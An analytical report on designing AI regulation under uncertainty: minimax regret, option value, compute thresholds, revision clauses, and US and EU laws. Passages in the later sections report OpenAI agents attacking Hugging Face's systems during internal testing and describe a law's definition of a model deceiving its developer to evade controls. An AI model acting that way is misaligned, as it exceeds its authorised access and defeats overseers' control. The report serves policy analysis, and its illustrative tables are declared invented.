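### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, built a practical method around regret. They wrote for cases of deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Their method, robust decision making, looks for a policy that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures:

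1. Use a computer to generate many futures, including some that look implausible.
2. Find a policy with small regret in most of them.
3. Search for futures in which that policy fails badly.
4. Improve the policy and search again.
5. When no further improvement seems possible, work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another policy became the better bet.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. They began with 16 fixed policies, each speeding up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a set amount. Every policy failed badly in at least one scenario. Mild policies did too little when the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell, and a crash programme wasted money when the problem would have gone away without it.

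Policies that set a target and adjusted the effort to meet it did better. But one of them ruined the economies of poorer countries in a future where cleaning up cost about ten times as much as in the past, because the government kept to its target. Lempert and colleagues therefore added a safety valve that relaxed the target if costs exceeded 1 per cent of GDP. The new policy still had high regret in 51 of 2,278 futures, but a policymaker would have to think each of those 51 nearly ten times as likely as any other future to prefer the best alternative. People who can't agree on exact probabilities may still agree on whether they are that high.

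Climate economists use the same ideas. Cai (2025) reviews this work in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* and finds that maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so. Rennels and colleagues applied minimax regret to their 100 versions of the climate-economy models. The resulting policy ends net carbon emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that is best if every version is equally likely. Warming under this policy peaks between 1.8 and 2.6 °C, depending on the version, but can reach 5 °C under some other candidate policies.

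Most of that caution comes from versions in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists disagree about whether it does. Rennels and colleagues also chose a policy by its average regret, which gives the worst case less weight, and the result was nearly the same until 2050.

### An illustrative table for AI policy

AI policy has no models like these, so the numbers below are invented to show how the method works. They represent losses to society in arbitrary units, with regret in brackets. On the slow trajectory, AI improves little after GPT-4. The actual trajectory is what happened up to December 2026. On the faster trajectory, similar systems arrive a couple of years sooner.

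| | Slow | Actual | Faster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 (0) | 7 (3) | 10 (6) | 6 |
| Fixed reporting threshold | 2 (1) | 6 (2) | 9 (5) | 5 |
| Reporting threshold that officials update | 3 (2) | 4 (0) | 6 (2) | 2 |
| Compute ceiling | 8 (7) | 5 (1) | 4 (0) | 7 |

The ceiling does worst on the slow trajectory, where it denies people useful models that would have been harmless. The fixed threshold imposes little burden but goes out of date. Updating the threshold takes more official time, which is wasted if AI stalls, but it is never more than 2 units from the best choice, so it is clearly the policy to adopt by minimax regret.

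Now suppose that the faster trajectory ends in catastrophe unless there is a ceiling, and that everything else stays the same.

| | Loss on the faster trajectory | Regret there | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Fixed reporting threshold | 90 | 86 | 86 |
| Reporting threshold that officials update | 60 | 56 | 56 |
| Compute ceiling | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The ceiling had the largest regret of the four and now has by far the smallest. It becomes the better choice once the loss with an updated threshold exceeds 11, which is less than twice the original 6 and far below 60. Even if the ceiling worked so poorly that the loss on the faster trajectory was 52, its largest regret would be 7, against 8 for the updated threshold.

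The ranking therefore depends on how bad the worst case is, which is what supporters and opponents of a ceiling disagree about. MIRI's comparison with driving through fog towards a cliff assumes numbers like those in the second table. Someone who expects AI to cause fraud, lost jobs and the occasional serious cyberattack assumes numbers like those in the first. Minimax regret does not settle who is right, but it shows that the two sides could agree on everything else and still want opposite policies.

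### A power to update that nobody uses

The updated threshold has low regret only if officials change the number. If they never do, the losses are those of a fixed threshold (2, 6 and 9), and the largest regret is 5 instead of 2. If they also spend time on reviews that lead nowhere, a fixed threshold dominates an updatable one that is never updated. If there is an even chance that officials will act in time, the average loss on the faster trajectory is 7.5 and the regret is 3.5.

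The pessimistic figure is the realistic one so far, because neither the US nor the EU ever used its power to change a threshold. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends both rules that respond quickly to changing conditions and regulators with the capacity and resources to act early. A government that adopts an updatable threshold without such regulators is in effect choosing the second row of the table.

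The regret of some other proposals is easy to estimate roughly. The US cluster reports would have cost very little, so their regret on the slow trajectory is close to zero. But reports prevent harm only if somebody acts on them, so in a catastrophe this policy could do almost as badly as no rule. A six-month pause would have cost more and probably achieved little on the actual trajectory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends spending on measures that are useful in many scenarios, such as evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research. It concedes that many of these may not be ready if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some laboratory leaders expect.

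### Adding an option can change the winner

Regret is measured against the best available option, so adding an option can change the ranking of the others even if nobody would choose the new one. Suppose the faster trajectory is moderately bad, with losses of 15, 13, 9 and 4 for the four policies in table order. Then somebody proposes a complete ban on advanced AI, with losses of 20 on the slow trajectory, 15 on the actual one and 1 on the faster one.

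| | Largest regret without the ban | Largest regret with the ban on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 11 | 14 |
| Fixed reporting threshold | 9 | 12 |
| Reporting threshold that officials update | 5 | 8 |
| Compute ceiling | 7 | 7 |
| Ban | – | 19 |

The ban has the largest regret, but including it changes the choice from the updated threshold to the ceiling. A campaigner who wanted a ceiling could therefore gain by proposing a ban. This danger concerns Anderson and Zachary because Britain's electricity network operator uses minimax regret each year to decide which reinforcement projects to start. In one of their examples with three possible projects, the rule selects only project Y. If project Z is withdrawn, it selects X and Y, even though it had not selected Z when Z was available. The rule can also produce a cycle when it compares options two at a time, preferring y to x, z to y and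 x to z.

Sensitivity to irrelevant options provably cannot be fixed within the regret method. Any regret-based rule that ignores such options, and meets some modest technical conditions, amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one makes manipulation harder, because one extreme proposal moves the median much less than it moves the best.

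There is also some reason for a proposal's regret to depend on which other options were available. If a government chose a threshold when it could have adopted a ban that would have prevented more harm, it gave up more than it would have if no ban had been possible. This reasoning applies only to options that a government could have adopted, and people disagree about which those are. ControlAI presented its plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years as a serious proposal, while many governments would not regard it as an option they could adopt.

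### Which trajectories count?

In both versions of the example, deleting the column for the actual trajectory would not change any policy's largest regret, because every maximum comes from the slow or the faster trajectory. This is typical of the method. Anderson and Zachary show that if a planner chooses n numbers, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many the analysts studied. The result requires that regret in each scenario rise steadily as the planner moves away from that scenario's best choice. A government choosing a single number, such as the height of a compute ceiling, would rely on at most two scenarios. Anderson and Zachary object that planners who adopt the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may end up with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

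Dominitz and Manski describe two ways to get the list of scenarios wrong. One is "incredible certitude", or ruling out possibilities without good grounds, as an analyst in 2023 would have done by leaving out every trajectory with cheap, capable small models. The other, which they call nihilism, is admitting so many possibilities that credible evidence no longer counts. If the analyst had admitted every disaster anyone could describe, minimax regret would have recommended whatever prevented the worst of them.

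According to Lempert and colleagues, Savage knew of a related problem. When a group uses the rule, a view counts equally whether one person holds it or nearly everyone does. Lempert and colleagues advise starting with too many futures, because leaving out an important one does more damage than including an impossible one, and then closely examining the few that decide the result. In the AI example, that means debating in detail whether systems on the faster trajectory could cause losses of 100 and whether a ceiling would prevent them.

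### What ignoring probabilities costs

An official using minimax regret would choose the ceiling in the catastrophic version even if the faster trajectory had a one-in-a-million chance, and would then be ignoring evidence about how unlikely that trajectory was. The next table gives expected losses for two officials. The first assigns probabilities of 50, 48 and 2 per cent to the slow, actual and faster trajectories, and the second assigns 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

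| | Mild worst case, 2% | Mild worst case, 20% | Catastrophic worst case, 2% | Catastrophic worst case, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 23.2 |
| Fixed reporting threshold | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 21.2 |
| Reporting threshold that officials update | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 14.8 |
| Compute ceiling | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

If the worst case is mild, both officials should choose the updated threshold, even though they disagree about probabilities. If it is catastrophic, the first should still choose the updated threshold, but the second should choose the ceiling. Ranking the policies by expected regret gives the same order, since the two measures differ by the same amount for every policy.

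If the slow and actual trajectories are equally likely, the ceiling becomes the better bet once the chance of the catastrophic trajectory exceeds about 5 per cent. This answers the question Lempert and colleagues ask at the end of their method. It is more useful to argue about whether the chance exceeds that threshold than about its exact value.

Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise for people who can agree on limits to the probabilities but not on exact figures. The planner considers every set of probabilities within those limits and picks the policy whose expected regret is smallest in the least favourable case. Suppose everyone accepts that the catastrophic trajectory has at most a 5 per cent chance. The worst expected regret of the updated threshold is then

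0.05 × 56 + 0.95 × 2 = 4.7

which is lower than the ceiling's 7. The updated threshold remains the choice until the agreed limit reaches about 9 per cent. This uses the little that the parties do agree on, and no longer lets a one-in-a-million disaster decide everything. It still requires them to agree on a limit.

### The value of keeping options open

The table also treats policy as a single decision, although governments and companies can often wait, learn and choose again. Waiting is worth most when one of the choices is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the development of wild land. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but one that develops it cannot undo that if it then learns that the land was more valuable wild. Preservation therefore has an extra value, even for someone who is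 not averse to risk, that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits omits. The OECD defines this quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

Publishing a model's weights fits the description well. In another invented example, a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it brings a benefit of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 30 if it is dangerous. The developer can release it now or test it for a year first, which reduces the benefit to 8.

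| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.0 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, release | 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 30 = 0.4 |
| Wait a year, learn which it is, release only if harmless | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 |

Releasing now looks worthwhile because the expected result is positive, but waiting is worth three times as much if the tests give a clear answer. The information from the tests is worth 6.0, and the delay subtracts 1.6. If the tests are as ambiguous as Anthropic's biology trial was, the information is worth much less, but the delay still subtracts 1.6.

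Hanemann points out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the land was developed. This assumption largely holds for releasing weights, because a developer can test a model without releasing it. It holds much less well for training, because researchers learn a good deal about the dangers of a new kind of model only by building one, as they did with reasoning models. Option value therefore gives a stronger reason to delay releasing weights than to delay training.

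Policies can be hard to undo as well. An international ban might become permanent, as Bostrom fears, and lifting export controls might not bring back the Chinese buyers that American chipmakers have lost. Doing nothing can also close off options. A register of AI chips would have been of some use on every trajectory in the table, but it is much harder to create now than it was in 2023.

Option value is also a reason to begin with a threshold and impose a ceiling if the evidence starts to point to the catastrophic trajectory. In the example, this has a smaller worst-case regret than an immediate ceiling if the switch comes early enough to keep the loss on that trajectory below 11. Without a switch, the loss is 60. Governments could easily switch too late, since even Anthropic, with far better information, may have been months late in recognising that it had crossed its own threshold.

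## How can a rule be written to survive a wrong forecast?

People drafting an AI rule may regulate the right quantity but misjudge how fast it will change, as most people in 2024 probably did with algorithmic efficiency. Or they may regulate a quantity that later matters less, as training compute did after reasoning models appeared. Officials can correct the first mistake by revising a number in the rule, but the second requires other safeguards.

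### A duty to revise the number

The EU's AI Act has the strongest revision clause of any threshold law so far. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but it sets no deadline. It also leaves the direction of the change unclear, because its example reasons include algorithmic improvements, which can justify lowering the threshold, and better hardware, which can justify raising it.

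In July 2025, EU member states were due to be briefed on a change to the threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for developers to contest their classification. A year later the threshold was still 10²⁵.

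California's legislators considered a similar power and dropped it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft of SB 53 that would have let the state's attorney general, starting in 2027, update the threshold. Under the final law, officials can only recommend changes.

One way to deal with unused powers is to make change the default. A law could multiply the threshold by a stated factor every January unless the regulator published reasons for choosing another number. The factor would itself be a forecast, but officials could correct it every year.

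A regulator cannot fix a wrong measure by promptly revising the threshold. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy staff note that periodic updates would be enough if more efficient pre-training were the only change. But distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training have also changed how much ability a model gains from a given number of operations.

### Several triggers at once

A law with two triggers can apply when a model meets both or when it meets either, and the choice greatly affects which models the law covers. Suppose that each trigger misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly catches 10 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

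| | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 30% | 10% |
| Both required | 51% | 1% |
| Either is enough | 9% | 19% |

In practice, triggers are rarely independent. Training compute and training cost both miss models that are cheap to train, so a law that uses one gains little coverage by accepting the other as an alternative. Capability tests and user numbers measure something different. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. Both are available only after training, so they can supplement an early compute filter but not replace it.

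Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the process. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments in March removed this clause, leaving a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the clause was removed before it could be tested. It would probably have missed many distilled models because distillation is so cheap; Stanford researchers spent less than $600 imitating GPT-3 in 2023.

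### Designating a model below the threshold

The European Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria it should consider, including test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under Recital 111, the Commission should assess these criteria as a whole instead of relying on a single test. A model offered to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model.

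Designation guards against a wrong measure because officials can respond to what a model does, however its developer trained it. But someone has to notice the model, gather the evidence and defend the decision. In February 2026 the Commission moved the criteria for designation down its list of priorities, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission's small evaluation unit also has to examine the models above the threshold.

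Timing also limits the power to designate models, because officials will usually learn what a small model can do only after its release. The developer can still add safeguards at that point if the model runs on its own servers, but if the weights are public, designation comes too late to prevent anyone from obtaining the model.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose attaching legal duties to companies. Their sample text would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, but a law of this kind would have covered OpenAI regardless of which technique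 came next.

They compare AI companies to banks. A drug stays the same once it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Some dangers in AI also arise from how a company works. A thief might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the security systems. A company might own one model that acts skilfully on its own and a weaker one that knows dangerous biology, and the two together could be riskier than either alone.

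Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to laws triggered by dangerous capabilities, because a company could avoid the duties by not looking for those capabilities. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* faces this problem in a serious form, since Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal centre develop and regularly update a definition based on capabilities. The problem would shrink if a company's spending decided whether it had to test for dangerous capabilities, and the results decided only what safeguards it needed.

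California and New York rely partly on company size. Their strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The revenue figure includes affiliates, so a company can't avoid the duties by splitting itself up. Both states also require large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

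A spending trigger still rests on a forecast. A $1 billion trigger might have missed Anthropic in 2023, depending on its plans and on what it spent on research besides compute. A spending trigger also excludes small developers by design. California's legislators acknowledge in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

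### A threshold that follows the frontier

Lawmakers can also define the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far, so that they don't have to predict how fast training runs will grow. If the fraction is one tenth, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models above the threshold each year until 2028, though Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent interval runs from 6 to 35.

The EU and California have both adopted the idea without expressing it as a number. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 requires officials to recommend definitions that keep the law focused on the frontier.

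A threshold tied to the size of the largest training run has three weaknesses. That size may be a trade secret. One unusually large run raises the threshold for everyone, so a single company could release its competitors from their duties. And as the threshold rises, the law stops covering older models, even though they have not become any safer.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide whether a rule is still worth keeping. Like a pause with a fixed end, such a rule is less of a burden if the danger never arrives, but it may lapse while the danger remains. In New York's milder version, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement from 2027 to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew it at least every two years. The renewal updates the state's records on the company's owners and contacts, but it does not require legislators to reconsider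 the law.

Opponents of a rule with an expiry date only have to block its renewal, which is usually easier than repealing it. Drafters could reduce this risk by letting expensive duties, such as compulsory testing, expire while the reporting duties continue. Legislators would then at least have current information when deciding whether to renew the expensive duties.

### Actions set off by incidents

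A rule triggered by incidents does not depend on a forecast of when a danger will arrive. In California, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and in New York they will have 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The rule still depends on a forecast of what the first serious warning will look like. California's definition covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. Nothing reported about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face suggests harm on that scale. The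 law would therefore require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way, even though the attack was serious enough for OpenAI to halt some of its training.

A better definition would include any unauthorised entry by an AI system into another organisation's computers. That would produce more reports, many of them trivial, so the first duty should be light, such as preserving the records and telling the regulator. The regulator could then order new tests if the records gave cause for concern.

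### Collecting information early

Ball and Ramakrishnan see reducing uncertainty about the risks as one of the main tasks of AI regulation, and perhaps the most important for now. Reporting duties help with this, and they impose little burden if the danger never comes. If it does come, officials already know who is developing what and can compare new reports with those from earlier years.

The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the omissions and keep the full versions for five years. An investigator could then consult the full versions after an incident.

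A small agency would probably find a short quarterly list of figures, always in the same format, more useful than hundreds of pages of risk assessment. The list could include total compute, the largest run and the number of serious incidents.

### A rule of 2023, redrafted

Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. Suppose its drafters had kept the reporting duties but added three of these features:

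1. The threshold for each year is one tenth of the largest training run known at the end of the previous year. Officials announce it in January, and it stays fixed until December.
2. A developer with a model above the threshold must also report on its other advanced models, including those that only its own staff use.
3. Officials may designate a model below the threshold if tests show that it performs about as well as the models above it.

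Drafters could have written rules this way without hindsight. EU negotiators agreed on a designation power and a frontier-based definition that December, and American financial regulators had long attached duties to firms. The next table applies the first feature, on the assumption that both versions of the rule stayed in force until the end of 2026 and that nobody completed a larger run in secret.

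| Period | Largest earlier run | Redrafted threshold | Models above 10²⁶ | Models above the redrafted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | None known | Gemini Ultra |
| 2024 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | None released | GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 |
| 2025 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | Grok-3, probably Claude Opus 4 | Those two and many other leading models |
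| 2026 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | About 30 in total by the start of 2027 (forecast) | 14 to 16 new ones a year (forecast) |

The redrafted threshold would have helped most in 2024, when the original covered no released model. OpenAI would have had to tell the government about o1 during its development, so officials could have learned about reasoning training before the public did. Setting the threshold at one tenth of the largest run is somewhat arbitrary, but setting it at half would also have covered GPT-4o and o1.

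The duty to report on other models would have covered OpenAI's small reasoning models, some of which may have fallen below even the redrafted threshold. By 2026 it would also have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during internal testing and the models speeding up research at Anthropic. The duty would not have prevented the attack, but officials would have known in advance that OpenAI was testing such agents.

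Designation would have achieved much less. It is the only one of the three features that could have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just below the threshold for 2025. But DeepSeek had already published the weights, and an American order could hardly have made a Chinese company report its plans. The same would have been true of Kimi K3 in 2026, if it fell below that year's threshold.

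The redraft would have worked less well if AI had stalled after GPT-4. Without a larger training run, the threshold would have stayed at 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP while chips became cheaper, so more and more developers would have had to report models that nobody was worried about. An expiry date after three years would have limited this unnecessary reporting. The redraft also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which the company responsible would have to report.

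### The case for a simple, fixed rule

Rules that change are harder to plan for. A company decides on a data centre years before using it and may not know which duties will apply by then. In April 2026 Bertuzzi described the EU threshold as an early test of how well regulation can adapt while remaining legally predictable. The redrafted rule reduces the problem by fixing each year's number in advance, but the number would still change every January during a long project.

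Discretion also gives companies and governments something to lobby for. France and Germany openly wanted the EU threshold raised to help their own firms. The US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with a right of appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. A Lawfare article describes the plan and the two main objections to it, that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would be stifling. Its author thinks careful design can answer both. Such a body could probably update its rules faster than Congress could, but the companies it regulated would have a strong interest in the result.

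Discretion can be dangerous even without lobbying, because a company can't prepare for unspecified criteria. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly uses such criteria to hold back new models. American courts may also refuse to uphold a broad power to redefine which models a law covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two reasons: judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and they expect Congress to authorise major decisions explicitly.

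A fixed compute threshold avoids most of these difficulties, and CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a high one automatically spares small developers. The rule applies without anyone having to exercise judgement, so it can't go unused as a revision power can. A shared number also saves companies work. California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶ operations, as does a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, though if the number is wrong, the error will affect all four.

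Fixing a rule's wording in a statute protects it from officials who want to change it, but not from legislators. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. By the end of March, before the law took effect, they had removed the yearly audit, the protections for whistleblowers and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and had cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

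A rule needs a more precise trigger when it imposes heavier duties. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. In California that would not be very burdensome, because the strictest duties apply only to companies with large revenues, and each can publish one framework for all its models. In the EU, a developer has to evaluate every model above the threshold, so an outdated threshold wastes far more effort. A government can therefore accept a crude, fixed trigger for light duties, but for heavy ones it needs the staff to keep the trigger accurate.

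### Regulating how people use models

Another response to inference scaling is to regulate inference as well as training. Ansari lists several ways a developer can reach frontier capability below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones and spending more compute on each answer. Only the last adds nothing to training compute.

Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for governing inference, among them monitoring a model's written reasoning and controlling what agents can do. Major providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them, but that doesn't show it would be reliable for inspection. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state that ran the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards built into it. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on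 five.

Inference is harder to monitor than training. A few customers rent large clusters for months to train models, while inference involves enormous numbers of small requests that software sends to providers. Unlike reporting a training run, inspecting these requests intrudes on people's privacy because it exposes what they ask. Inspection also covers only models that run on a provider's servers, so it misses open-weight models on private machines.

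A spending trigger like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose could avoid some of these problems. A law that counted all of a company's spending on compute would include inference without anyone reading users' requests. The total would not show which customer was using 10,000 times the normal compute for one task, but the provider could see that in its billing records and report the few largest users.

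### Strengthening defences instead

All these designs try to track who has a capability. Some argue that this is bound to fail, because methods spread and open-weight models follow the frontier within months, so society should put its effort into withstanding misuse. Defenders can fix software flaws, keep backups and prepare hospitals without knowing which company will build the next dangerous model or how much compute it will take. Heim and Koessler say that where a threshold is set should depend partly on this ability to cope, which includes having competent, well-funded and stable institutions.

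Good defences are worth having even if AI progress stalls, since criminals exploit software flaws without AI. Choosing which attacks to prepare for still requires a forecast, but not one of how fast models will improve.

The maintainers of open-source software have seven or eight months before open-weight models catch up with today's frontier. They would have to work about three times as fast to meet that deadline for the flaws Anthropic has already reported. Paid help would probably speed up that work more directly than a threshold or a licence. Biological defences such as vaccines take much longer to prepare than a software fix, so a few months of restricted access would not be enough to build them from scratch. Governments would have to start well before a dangerous model appeared.
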